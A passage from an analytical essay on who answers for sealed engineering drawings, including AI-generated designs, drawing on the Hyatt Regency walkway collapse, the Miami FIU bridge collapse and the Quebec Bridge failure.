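But the court found that Bird did not need to supervise the architect because the architect was also licensed. It read the rules as forbidding engineers to seal the work of unlicensed subordinates without supervising it directly, since otherwise nobody with professional training would have controlled its quality. If AI is like an unlicensed drafter, Bird's argument fails, and the engineer must supervise the work as it develops. If AI is a tool, as Texas holds, the engineer who uses it is preparing the design, much as if using a calculator. NSPE's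 opinion uses both comparisons.

Calling AI a tool is convincing when the engineer runs the pipeline, sets the loads and limits, and intervenes along the way. It is less convincing when a developer sends a finished set of AI drawings and asks for a seal within days. Unlike Bird, who inherited another licensed professional's decisions, this engineer would inherit decisions that no licensed person had considered. The ruling also interprets only one state's law, and at least one other US licensing statute allows an engineer to seal plans by certain people who don't need a licence, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections.

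A rule that Missouri introduced in 2003, too late to apply to Bird, suggests what a thorough adoption would require. It covers engineers who take over from a colleague who is no longer available, or who adapt a standard design to a new site. The successor must perform all the professional services again, which means building a complete design file with the design criteria, calculations, code research and any necessary changes. The successor can keep the existing drafting, but must be able to prove that they did the required work.

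This would be a sensible standard for adopting AI designs. An engineer who rebuilt the design file would discover the hidden choices of load case, code edition and default value, and would meet the substance of NSPE's concern about late review, if not its exact wording. Rebuilding the file would also take up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. An engineer who specifies the loads and limits before the pipeline runs, and approves the main choices as it goes, produces much of the same file along the way. For most firms, early involvement should therefore be the safer and cheaper way to comply.

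### Does the seal turn the engineer into a moral crumple zone?

These rules leave the engineer fully responsible, even though a vendor may have chosen the software's defaults and an employer may have set the review hours. Under PEGNL's guideline, an engineer can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. None of the four documents in the table gives the engineer a right to see the vendor's default values or to demand more review time. Critics could reasonably argue that the seal makes the engineer a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

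Defenders of the seal can reply that, unlike an operator at Three Mile Island, the engineer can refuse. Nobody can legally use an engineer's seal without the engineer's consent, and the engineer usually has days or weeks to decide. NSPE's code even requires the engineer to notify the authorities and withdraw if a client or employer insists that they seal plans that don't meet engineering standards. A salaried engineer may lose their job for refusing, but Thompson's point about excuses applies here, because they still have a choice even if it is unpleasant.

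Responsible charge can also protect engineers, because it lets them tell an employer that they can't lawfully seal drawings without access to the load tables and enough time to check them. If boards routinely enforced the requirement, far fewer engineers would have to answer for designs they had not controlled.

Boards often wait for a complaint, and complaints don't necessarily concern the most dangerous work. The court observed that the case against Bird appeared to be part of the architect's dispute over fees, and it concerned plans that nobody had called unsafe. An engineer who skims and seals 1,600 AI-generated sheets may attract no attention until something fails. The board will then look for someone to discipline, and it can identify the engineer from the name on every sheet.

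The objection is therefore strong when an employer hands an engineer finished AI drawings and too little time to review them, and weak when the engineer chose the software and set its inputs. A board can distinguish these cases by asking whether the engineer had the information, competence and time to review the drawings, and the authority to refuse to seal them. An engineer who sealed drawings without enough time to review them would still be at fault. But if the board punished only that engineer, the firm could give the next set of drawings to another engineer with just as little time.

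PEGNL's guideline partly addresses this by requiring firms to approve the tools their staff use, set up quality checks on AI output, audit the systems and train their engineers. Other boards with authority over firms could impose similar duties, but these duties would not cover the people who build the software.

### Licensing the people who build the AI

NSPE wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also wants software upgrades held to the same standard of care as the original launch. This would matter for a design pipeline because an update could change a default value without anyone at the engineering firm noticing.

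In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) makes the broader proposal that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence. They would have to complete standardised training, demonstrate competence, and follow technical and ethical standards, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma argues that companies are under too much pressure to release products quickly, that governments lack the expertise and agility to control them alone, and that lawsuits have achieved little. A licence would give individual engineers a reason and the standing to refuse when a company rushes a product.

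Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and built, tested and deployed some in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. A licensed developer who could lose their career over such errors would have been more likely to object.

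In the Bird decision, the court quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who wrote that licensing should protect the public and not become "an economic weapon intended to strengthen the licensees". That warning applies to NSPE's proposal because NSPE represents licensed engineers, who might gain work and influence if AI development required something like their licence. The proposal may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask exactly which errors a licence would prevent.

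Many people contribute to a general-purpose language model, and none of them may know that someone will use it to design a beam, so it would be hard to name one developer with anything like responsible charge over its engineering advice. Licensing makes more sense for the people who turn a general model into a structural design product, because they make engineering decisions when they choose the code editions, default limits and list of checks. Structural engineering also has the exams and technical codes that Sharma's wider profession would still need to create.

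A licensed engineer at the vendor could seal a statement of what the product covers, which defaults it uses and where it has failed in testing. The engineer of record would have better information and be less likely to become a scapegoat. But the vendor's engineer would not know the building, and each engineer might assume the other had checked the loads, just as the firms at Grenfell assumed others had checked the cladding. Missouri's rules suggest a partial solution. When one licensed professional's work goes into another's documents, each seals their own part and adds a note stating what they are responsible for. Bird added no such note, so he became responsible for the whole project, including the parts the architect had drawn.

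## How a design changes on its way to the fabricator, as at the Hyatt Regency

After the engineer of record seals the structural drawings, a fabricator makes the steel pieces from them. The structural drawings show the position and size of each beam. The fabricator also needs to know where to drill each hole, how long to cut each piece and which welds to make, and puts this information on shop drawings. Redrawing a building this way creates many chances to change the design, sometimes without anyone noticing. On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. A change made for the shop drawings had doubled the load on the joints that failed, and apparently nobody had calculated whether they could carry it.

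### "Reviewed" or "approved"

The engineer of record checks the shop drawings before the fabricator cuts any steel. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) explains that this check confirms the fabricator has understood the design, and that nobody should rely on it to find the designer's own errors. Under delegated design, the engineer of record formally assigns part of the design, such as the steel connections, to another party. The check then has to achieve more, because the shop drawings contain engineering decisions that the engineer of record has not seen before.

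The engineer returns the drawings with a stamp. "Approved" means the engineer accepts the connection details and fabrication can start, while "reviewed" could mean only that somebody has looked at them. Some engineers prefer the weaker word because they worry that a court would treat "approved" as a guarantee of everything on the sheet, including dimensions that are the fabricator's responsibility. In *Connection Design Responsibility*, Carter (2009), AISC's chief structural engineer, jokes about a museum of stamps with creative ways to say "everything but 'approved'".

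Stamping shop drawings "reviewed" rather than "approved" protects an engineer less than it seems to. The Hyatt specifications required the structural engineer to approve the shop drawings before work started, according to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017). The engineer's firm returned the drawings with its review stamp, and the fabricator went ahead. A court later treated the engineers as having approved them.

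### One rod or two

Three walkways crossed the hotel lobby. The second-floor walkway ran directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway ran to one side. The second- and fourth-floor walkways hung from the roof on six steel rods. At each pair of rods, a hollow box beam ran across the walkway. The fabricator made each beam by welding two steel channels together along their edges. Each rod passed through a hole near the end of the beam, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up.

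Let P be the design load that one walkway puts on each rod. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives P as about 90 kilonewtons (kN).

In the original design, one continuous rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. The upper part of the rod carried 2P, but the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried only P, because the load from the second floor went straight up the rod.

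As built, one rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. A second rod, attached to the beam about 10 centimetres from the first, ran down to the second floor. The second-floor walkway therefore hung from the fourth-floor beam, and the nut under that beam had to hold up both walkways, which doubled its load. The same thing happens if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

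The building code also required a reserve of strength. For these joints, the capacity had to be at least 1.67 times the design load.

| Fourth-floor joint | One continuous rod | Two offset rods |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | P = 90 kN | 2P = 181 kN |
| Capacity expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average capacity, estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Capacity as a share of the code's | 60% | 27% |

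The change doubled the load on the joint but hardly affected its strength, so a joint with 60 per cent of the capacity it needed would now have only 30 per cent (91 kN / 302 kN = 0.30). The bureau's best-known figure, 31 per cent, is instead the heaviest load on any of these joints when the walkways fell, 95 kN, divided by the same 302 kN. The two figures agree because a joint fails when the load reaches its capacity. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals ruling on the engineers' licences, mistakenly gives 31 per cent as the capacity. The bureau estimated the capacity as built at 27 per cent, slightly below half of 60. It had found that the strength varied with the size of the welds.

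People accounted for at most 11 of the 95 kN, and the rest was the weight of the walkways. At two of the six joints, the estimated average capacity was below that weight alone.

The fabricator's change was not the only fault. The third-floor walkway kept its continuous rods and did not fall, but its joints had only about 53 per cent of the expected capacity. The rods were also too weak. Bernhardt calculates that they could safely carry 93 kN, but the upper rods had a design load of 181 kN in either arrangement. The stronger steel the designers had intended would have raised the safe load only to 155 kN.

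The collapse required both the weak joint and the change to two rods. Without the change, the heaviest load on any joint that evening would have been about 51 kN, well below the original joints' capacity of 91 kN. If the designers had given the original joint the 151 kN capacity expected under the code, it could have carried that night's 95 kN load even with two rods.

### How nobody came to calculate the joint

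A firm later named G.C.E. International (GCE) did the structural design. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer in charge of the work. Havens Steel was the fabricator. Bernhardt's account follows Luth's *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse* (2000), which includes facts that did not come out during the litigation.

The first project engineer and senior designer left GCE early on and took their knowledge of the design with them. Duncan's preliminary sketches of the joint included loads, but the final structural drawing left them out. It also omitted the plates needed to stiffen the beam and specified ordinary steel for the rods instead of high-strength steel. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the joint, but Havens thought GCE had already designed it. Part of the reason, according to an O'Reilly chapter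 on the case, is that a detailer normally chose a connection from AISC's manual only if the structural drawings did not show one, and these drawings showed one.

Havens had engineers who could have designed the joint. But it had become too busy and passed the unfinished shop drawings to an outside detailing firm, according to a 2007 ethics column by Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). The detailer saw no loads given for the connection and no request to design it, assumed that somebody had already done the calculations, and did none.

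Havens wanted to change to two rods because a continuous rod would have needed a screw thread along its length. The parties dispute how GCE learned of the change. Havens swore that it telephoned GCE for approval, and GCE denied receiving the call. But Hoke (2011), drawing on what the engineers told ASCE and the licensing board, says the engineer approved the change by telephone and asked for a written request, which never came. Hoke also says the engineer did a few calculations during the call.

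The appeal court accepted that Havens had proposed the change to Duncan and that Duncan had approved it. It inferred that he had not done the calculations needed to show the change was safe. Duncan testified that he had checked one aspect of the beam's strength, but GCE's files contained no record of this. One of the architects testified to asking Duncan about the two rods and being told they were sound. The engineers said this conversation had been about appearance, but the court could not see why an architect would consult a structural engineer about that.

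The change from one rod to two was on the shop drawings that GCE stamped, so the disputed telephone call matters less than it seems. While checking the drawings, a GCE technician asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and about the change. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". Bernhardt mentions only the question about strength, which Duncan answered from memory.

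GCE received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, with a request for quick approval, and returned them on 26 February. Its own procedures required a detailed check of unusual connections such as this one. Duncan spot-checked parts of the drawings but not this joint. The drawings did not show the joint in detail, so a reviewer had to put the pieces together on paper or mentally to see how it worked, which Duncan did not do. According to Texas A&M University, he received his Missouri licence the day after GCE returned the drawings.

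The engineers had another chance in October 1979, when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid GCE an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, and GCE reported that it had checked the walkways and found them "satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel. According to the architect's log for that month, workers refused to work on a walkway, apparently the fourth-floor one, because of a comment by the team inspecting the roof connections. GCE had asked three times for a representative on site during construction, but the owner did not want to pay for one.

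Of these people, only Duncan and Gillum clearly had what they needed to judge the joint. The detailer did not have the loads. The technician noticed the change but could only ask about it. Duncan could get the loads, knew how to do the calculation and could have sent the drawings back. Gillum could have done the same, though he told ASCE that he was responsible for roughly 10 engineers with six or seven projects each. Nobody can check 60 or 70 projects in detail, but Gillum was president of the firm and had some control over how many it accepted.

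### Why the engineers lost their appeal

The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and issued a 442-page decision in November 1985. The board then revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. The engineers appealed, and in 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the penalties.

The engineers' main defence was that their profession customarily left steel connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom cannot override a statute. Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole structural project, and it did not require a fabricator's employees to hold a licence. The court found it inconceivable that legislators had meant to excuse licensed engineers from responsibility for decisions by people who needed no licence.

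Gillum also argued that Havens had produced its shop drawings after he sealed the structural ones, and that he had no authority over the people who drew them. This was his most sympathetic argument, since responsibility ought to come with authority. The court relied on the statute, under which his seal covered the whole project because, like Bird in the warehouse case, he had added no note limiting his responsibility. He also had more authority than he admitted. Although he could not give orders to Havens's staff, they needed his firm's approval of their drawings before starting work.

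Gillum and GCE objected to being disciplined for Duncan's mistakes. They argued that under Missouri law an engineer's licence is a personal right based on individual qualifications, and cited cases in which courts had refused to discipline estate agents for their employees' faults. The court answered that the engineering statute was different because it made a named engineer responsible to protect the public. The court also upheld the finding that Gillum was personally at fault for sealing a drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it.

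The engineers, charged with "gross negligence", called the term unconstitutionally vague, but the court thought any engineer would understand that it meant something worse than ordinary carelessness. The commission had defined it as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The engineers also argued that specifying the wrong steel for the rods had not caused the collapse, since the rods did not break. The court replied that licence discipline depends on breaching a duty, so the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. The mistakes did not each have to be grossly negligent, because the commission could judge the engineers' conduct as a whole.

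The appeal succeeded on one point. The commission had found Gillum guilty of misconduct over the review that followed the roof collapse, but the board's complaint had not included that charge, so the court reversed that finding but left the penalties in place.

The court called the engineer's duty "non-delegable". An engineer can have somebody else design a connection, but still answers for the result as if they had designed it themselves. The engineer doesn't have to do every calculation, but relying on the fabricator is no defence before the licensing board. The ruling did not decide what Havens owed to anyone. A grand jury found no evidence of a crime, according to Bernhardt, and many of the civil claims ended in settlements.

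Rechtien, a lawyer and engineer, suspects in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that the scale of the disaster influenced the court, although legally it should not have. This is plausible, because the opinion refers repeatedly to the danger of the walkways. But the court also had a sound reason to do so, because a walkway hanging above a crowded lobby demands more care than most structures. Rechtien also notes that GCE's rule about checking unusual connections became evidence against the company, so a firm may be worse off with a policy it ignores than with no policy.

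ASCE held its own inquiry into Gillum, who was a member, and its Committee on Professional Conduct recommended expelling him. The society's board instead found him "vicariously responsible" but "not guilty of gross negligence nor of unprofessional conduct", and suspended him for three years. The evidence seems to fit the committee's view better, because Gillum sealed a drawing he had not reviewed and could not show that anyone else had reviewed it. The board may have had more sympathy for a busy manager who trusted a colleague, which was probably common practice at many of its members' own firms.

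ASCE was much clearer about future projects. In October 1985, a month before the commission's decision, it adopted a policy that made the engineer of record responsible for the structural design of all steel structures, including their connections. Gillum's own professional society had therefore rejected his argument from custom before the commission did.

### Rules for delegated connections today

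*Preventing Structural Failures Through Improved Communication of Design Intent*, by the law firm Stites & Harbison, reports that AISC revised its *Code of Standard Practice* after the collapse. AISC took almost three decades to address delegated design directly. Carter recalls about 40 years of argument over who should design connections. Attempts to cover delegation in the 2000 and 2005 editions failed, and only the proposal for the 2010 edition let engineers of record assign a connection to a licensed engineer working for the fabricator.

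The current Code would make the Hyatt misunderstanding much less likely, because the engineer of record must now state, for every connection, whether the design is complete, a detailer will finish it, or the fabricator's engineer will design it. Duncan's sketch would have broken this rule. For connections that the fabricator's engineer designs, AISC adds several steps:

- The fabricator submits sample calculations early, and the engineer of record confirms in writing that they meet the contract's requirements or asks for changes.
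- The fabricator supplies the connection calculations and shows which connection on the shop drawings each one belongs to.
- The connection engineer confirms in writing that the shop drawings incorporate the designs correctly.
- The engineer of record still reviews and approves the shop drawings.

Some of the Code's provisions also have legal force. Modern Steel Construction's *The IBC and AISC 303 Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings* explains that the International Building Code adopts AISC's design specification, which invokes parts of the Code. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports that in 2022 AISC moved its rules on what structural design documents must contain into that specification.

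Carter says the engineer of record may rely on the connection engineer's work, and that nobody has to take responsibility for another party's negligence. This is hard to reconcile with *Duncan*. The Code mostly describes custom, and custom could not override the statute in that case. The fabricator's engineer must now be licensed, which answers one of the court's concerns, but the court's reasoning also covered connections designed by a fabricator's licensed engineers. Unless state law clearly provides otherwise, an engineer of record who delegates a connection should expect a licensing board to hold them responsible for it.

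Fabricators have good reasons for wanting to design connections. According to Informed Infrastructure's *Structural Solutions*, fabricators in the eastern United States have equipment and staff suited to different types of connection, so each can offer a lower price if it can choose the type. Stubbs, in *Strategies for Better Delegated Design in Structural Steel*, complains that engineers of record often give blanket instructions, such as to design every connection for the beam's full shear strength, instead of actual forces. This saves the engineer from listing the forces but makes many connections larger than necessary.

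Stubbs is mainly concerned with cost, but accurate forces also matter for safety. No one could have worked out the load on a Hyatt hanger from a blanket rule for the ends of beams.

Stubbs also objects to connection engineers sealing shop drawings, because the sheets include other people's work. He mentions cases in which connection engineers were liable for errors they had not made. AISC also discourages sealing every sheet, because it could confuse who is responsible for what. A sealed letter covering the calculations may be enough.

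### The same joint from an AI pipeline

Suppose an engineer uses an AI pipeline to design two galleries for a hotel lobby, one hanging below the other, and doesn't specify how the rods meet the beams. A language model adds a joint made of a rod, a hollow beam, a nut and a washer, similar to others in its training data, and marks it as complete. A second program turns the drawing into fabrication data, including a 3D model, a parts list and cutting files. Its settings allow no rod longer than 6 metres, so it divides each 9-metre rod at the upper gallery and moves the lower half 10 centimetres along the beam.

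The load on the upper joint has doubled from P to 2P, as it did at the Hyatt. But this joint looks much more finished than Duncan's sketch. Every nut has a part number, every hole lines up, and the software finds no collisions. The engineer assumes that the pipeline calculated the joint, and the fabricator assumes that the engineer did. In 1979 a careful detailer could have noticed that the loads were missing and asked for them, but the pipeline may fill in a plausible load that nobody calculated.

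If the engineer of record had assigned this joint to the fabricator's engineer, AISC's rule linking calculations to connections would expose the problem, because the joint would have no calculation. The fabricator's engineer's written confirmation could also expose it, if that engineer compared the calculations with the final model, in which the program had already divided the rods.

The error would probably get past other rules. Requiring a label on every connection doesn't help if the pipeline labels the joint "complete", because AISC requires separate calculations only for joints that the fabricator's engineer designs. If the label leaves the joint for a detailer to finish, the detailer may work from software output that the engineer of record has accepted, again without a new calculation. AISC doesn't intend that option for joints that need engineering, but somebody has to recognise that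 this joint does. The engineer of record might catch the error during approval, but that safeguard failed at the Hyatt Regency.

A joint can satisfy the rule about linked calculations and still be too weak. If the connection engineer receives a load of P from the original design and calculates the joint correctly for P, the paperwork will be complete, but the joint will have half the strength the changed design requires. The connection engineer has no duty to question that load, so the engineer of record has to compare the load path in the fabrication model with the one in the structural analysis.

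The engineer of record could close most of these gaps with two conditions in the contract. Every joint, including those the pipeline labels complete, would need a calculation that a named engineer has checked. Any program that divides, moves or replaces a load-bearing part would have to list the change and withdraw the earlier approval of the affected joint. In this example, the list would show a divided rod at each upper joint, and the engineer could see from a sketch of one joint that its load had doubled.

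## Independent checking by a second firm, and why it failed in Miami

The engineer who checks a joint often works for the firm that designed it and may share that firm's assumptions, software and deadlines. For unusual or especially dangerous structures, many authorities therefore require an independent check, also called peer review, by engineers outside the design team. Florida required one for a footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami, and an outside firm certified the design in February 2017. On 15 March 2018 the unfinished bridge fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles.

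### What makes a check independent

An independent check needs separate people, a separate calculation, a separate budget, and the authority to refuse a certificate. The checkers have to be separate from the designers because engineers rarely question an idea they helped to develop. The checkers need their own calculation because one that uses the designer's inputs can confirm a mistake, as it would have at Hartford.

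A separate budget for the check prevents the designer from saving money by shortening it. The project must also require the checker's certificate to go ahead, because otherwise the checker can only give advice.

Florida's rules did well at separating the checking firm's people and calculations from the designer's. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), the checking firm could have no other role in the project and had to use different programs from the designer's. But the designer chose the checking firm and negotiated its fee.

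### Two errors in one joint

FIU hired the contractor MCM to design and build the bridge, and MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers as its designer. The main span was a 53-metre concrete truss with a deck at the bottom, a canopy at the top, and a single row of sloping and upright members down the middle. The NTSB found no other bridge like it. If one joint in the row failed, nothing else could carry its load.

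At the north end, a sloping member (number 11) met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees, next to an upright one (number 12). Member 11 pushed both down and outwards, so the joint, called node 11/12, tended to slide off the end of the deck. Workers had cast the members onto concrete that had already hardened, and the design relied on friction and steel bars to stop the sliding:

V = 0.9 × μ × (A × f + P)

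Here V is the force the joint can resist, μ is a friction factor that FIGG took as 1.0, A is the area of steel crossing the joint, f is the strength of that steel, and P is the force pressing the two surfaces together.

In its design, FIGG used a sliding force of about 4,400 kilonewtons (kN), 46 per cent below the roughly 8,100 kN given by four models that federal engineers built after the collapse. FIGG had also modelled the completed bridge, and that model gave roughly 8,900 kN at this joint. NTSB could not determine why FIGG ignored that result.

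FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength by about 20 per cent. Designers usually multiply a structure's own weight by 1.25 to allow for error. But in this joint the weight also added strength by pressing the surfaces together, and a cautious designer reduces a helpful force, for instance by multiplying it by 0.9. FIGG multiplied this force, P, by 1.25 and included the weight of pedestrians, who might not be on the bridge.

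The two errors multiply, so a joint judged exactly strong enough using these figures would face a load about 2.2 times its real design strength (8,100 / 4,400 × 1.2). FIGG's drawings put 31 square centimetres of steel across the joint, but the federal engineers calculated that it needed about 84 more.

### A check that left out the joints

FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices check the design, so its price did not cover an outside check. In June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) told FIGG that the rules required an outside firm. The engineering firm Louis Berger offered a "very thorough" review for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. A day later Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

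Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure and examined the forces in its members, but did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not allow it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the contract's scope of work, and the design rules required the checker to consider the construction stages whatever the fee. Louis Berger still issued signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans complied.

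Louis Berger probably did more harm by leaving out the joints than by leaving out the construction stages. FIGG's model of the completed bridge had given the largest force at node 11/12, so a checker who modelled only the completed bridge could still have found the problem. The sliding force is the force in member 11 multiplied by the cosine of 32 degrees (about 0.85). Louis Berger needed to calculate that force and compare it with the strength of the joint.

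Louis Berger was not qualified for the work either. FDOT had rejected its application for complex concrete bridges in 2013 because its engineers had not shown the required five years of experience. Because of a technical error, FDOT's website still listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of the listing. FIGG did not ask for the official letter of qualification, and FDOT accepted the final certificates without checking its own records.

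Thirty-seven other reviewers from FIU, FDOT, the federal government and the county, including consultants, commented on the drawings. In June 2016 FDOT told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding at the joints during every stage of tensioning, and FIGG replied that it would verify the stresses at each step in the final design. FDOT did not check whether FIGG had done so. It described its own review as "high-level" and without calculations, and pointed out that the project also had an independent check.

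### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018 workers removed the temporary supports, and the span carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found damage at node 11/12. On 10 March contractors moved the span into place over the road and then loosened the steel rods inside member 11, which under the design were to be tight only for the move. The cracks grew much larger. MCM sent photographs to FIGG on 12 March, and FIGG replied the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue".

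FIGG proposed tightening the rods again, reasoning that since the cracks had worsened after the tension was released, reversing that step should help. The engineer of record regarded this as a return to a "pre-existing condition", not a design change, so nobody arranged an independent check. The NTSB considered the plan a design change that needed an engineer's seal and an outside review, because the span now rested on different supports and the cracks suggested that steel in the joint had stretched permanently or broken.

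Tightening the rods in member 11 also added more load to the joint than resistance. Because the member sloped at 32 degrees, tightening them pushed the joint outwards with 1.6 times the force that pressed it together. Even with FIGG's own friction factor of 1.0, each extra kilonewton of pressing force could resist only one kilonewton of sliding force.

The firm that would tighten the rods asked MCM whether the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge first. MCM answered that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety concern. On the morning of 15 March, according to the inspector's minutes, FIGG's engineer of record told a meeting that the cracks looked "more significant in person than on the photographs", but assured everyone that the span was safe. The crew had just finished tightening the rods when the span fell at 1.46 pm, with six lanes of traffic open underneath.

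Anyone could tell from the cracks that something was wrong, even without FIGG's calculations. Engineers often accept cracks up to 0.4 millimetres wide in reinforced concrete, and these were more than 40 times wider. All five organisations at the meeting knew about the cracks, and each had some power to act.

| Organisation | What it could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG, designer | Declare the bridge unsafe and ask for the road to close | Repeatedly said the cracks were not a safety issue |
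| MCM, contractor | Stop work and request lane closures, as it had before | Sent photographs, then arranged the tightening as a rush job |
| Bolton, Perez, FIU's inspector | Close the road, acting with FIU and FDOT | Recorded the cracks, asked for a written plan, and sent staff to watch |
| FIU, owner | Suspend the work | Relied on the other firms, having no licensed engineer on its staff |
| FDOT, road authority | Close the road itself | Attended the meeting, but had no inspector on site |

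Four of these organisations relied on the fifth to tell them whether its own design was safe. Bolton, Perez came closest to doing otherwise. It told investigators that it had asked at the meeting for a peer review of the repairs before they went ahead, but it had learned of the tightening only that morning, when preparations were already under way. By then a checker could no longer intervene by refusing a certificate and would have needed the power to stop the work.

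### What changed after the collapse

NTSB made 11 recommendations. It asked Florida to have independent checkers verify the forces at every joint, and to require proof of the checkers' qualifications before accepting their certificates. It also recommended requiring the firms involved to close the bridge and the road when structural cracks first appear during construction, and to install supports that can carry the bridge's full weight. It asked FDOT to inspect unusual bridges built by local bodies such as FIU. The other recommendations concerned design guidance and FIGG's own training and procedures.

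The report's summary says that checks will cover construction stages as well as joints, but the formal recommendation on checking mentions only joints. This may be because Florida's rules already required the checker to consider the stages. Louis Berger did not check the stages despite those rules, so repeating the requirement would have been better.

In July 2019 Florida passed a law that requires FDOT to review the design of any transport project on, over or under its land, whoever pays for it. FDOT had already reviewed the plans at FIU, so the law would help only if FDOT did more than it had done there. FDOT also drafted new wording under which local bodies would report dangerous cracks to its staff immediately. This is weaker than the automatic closure NTSB wanted, because somebody still has to decide that a crack is dangerous.

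FDOT's design manual (FDOT, 2021) places a structure in Category 2 unless its type is on a list of simpler ones. Category 2 is the class that had required an independent check at FIU. The list includes some standard steel footbridges but not concrete trusses. At the national level, NTSB's *Bridge Collapses and Other Infrastructure Failures* still listed its recommendation for a rule on sliding forces in concrete joints as open in December 2025, more than six years after NTSB made it.

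### The Quebec Bridge: nobody checked the consultant

The much older collapse of the Quebec Bridge in Canada shows what can happen when the checker has the final say on everything. The bridge was to have the world's longest cantilever span. According to the official findings in Structure magazine (2021), Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company designed the members that failed, and Theodore Cooper, the owner's eminent consulting engineer, examined and approved them. But nobody outside the project checked Cooper's own decisions.

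Late in the design, Cooper lengthened the main span from 488 to 549 metres, and nobody recalculated the stresses. The trade magazine ENR reports that the bridge was 18 per cent heavier than planned, while Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* gives 10 per cent. Both put the increase in stress at 7 per cent. By the time anyone noticed, the fabricator had made much of the steel, and Cooper accepted the higher stresses.

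Canada's minister of railways had recommended hiring a government engineer to check Cooper's work and have final authority over it. Cooper, the owner and Phoenix objected strongly, and the minister gave in. Cooper was in poor health in New York and never visited the site after work on the steel superstructure began.

In August 1907 several compression members were visibly bending. After a foreman stopped work on 27 August, Cooper's deputy went to New York to consult Cooper. Work resumed while the deputy was away. The owner's chief engineer supported this, having warned that a stoppage would damage morale and that workers might leave. Cooper telegraphed Phoenix to "add no more load to the bridge", but the bridge fell while his deputy was meeting Phoenix's chief engineer. ENR puts the death toll at 74, and *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* puts it at 75. The latter attributes the collapse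 mainly to badly designed latticing, the light bars that held the parts of each compression member together.

The official inquiry still concluded that everyone's "complete confidence" in Cooper "was deserved", according to Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*. That may be fair to the people who appointed him, but it is a poor reason for leaving his work unchecked, because a good record on ordinary bridges is weak evidence of how well an engineer will judge a span longer than anyone has built. FIGG's engineer of record for the Miami bridge was also experienced.

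### Matching the check to the risk

Some countries require a more independent check as the risk rises, since a full second calculation would be wasteful for a garden wall. Britain introduced certificates for the design and checking of highway structures in the 1970s, after several bridges around the world had failed, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. The procedure in Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025) and its successor also covers tunnels and temporary works.

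British highway structures fall into categories 0 to 3. For categories 0 and 1, the simplest, another engineer in the design team may check the design. Category 2 needs a separate team, which can be from the same firm, and category 3 needs a separate firm. FIGG's original plan to use another of its offices would have resembled a category 2 check, but a bridge as unusual as FIU's would almost certainly belong in category 3. According to an older edition of the Standards for Highways rules, technical approval does not change anyone's contractual or legal responsibilities, so a designer cannot pass them to the checker.

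German states license checking engineers individually. For larger or riskier buildings, one of these engineers checks the structural calculations, usually on behalf of the building authority, and often inspects the work on site. An official scale generally sets the fee according to the cost and difficulty of the structure. The scale addresses the weakness in Miami, where the checker cut its price by 45 per cent and then left the joints out of its check.

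There seem to be few published counts of the errors such checks find. Designers normally correct an error as soon as the checker reports it, and errors that both miss are discovered only if something goes wrong. The British and German systems make sense, but without detection rates it is hard to say how much safer it is to have a separate firm check a design than a separate team.

### Why a second check may add little

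If the designer's own review and the outside checker each miss 20 per cent of serious errors, and their misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of those errors get past both. But the misses can be related, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch and two engineers may share a textbook, a design code or a program. Two firms applying the design rules behind Sleipner A would both have overestimated the wall's strength.

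Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and ρ the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated. With equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means that both checks miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

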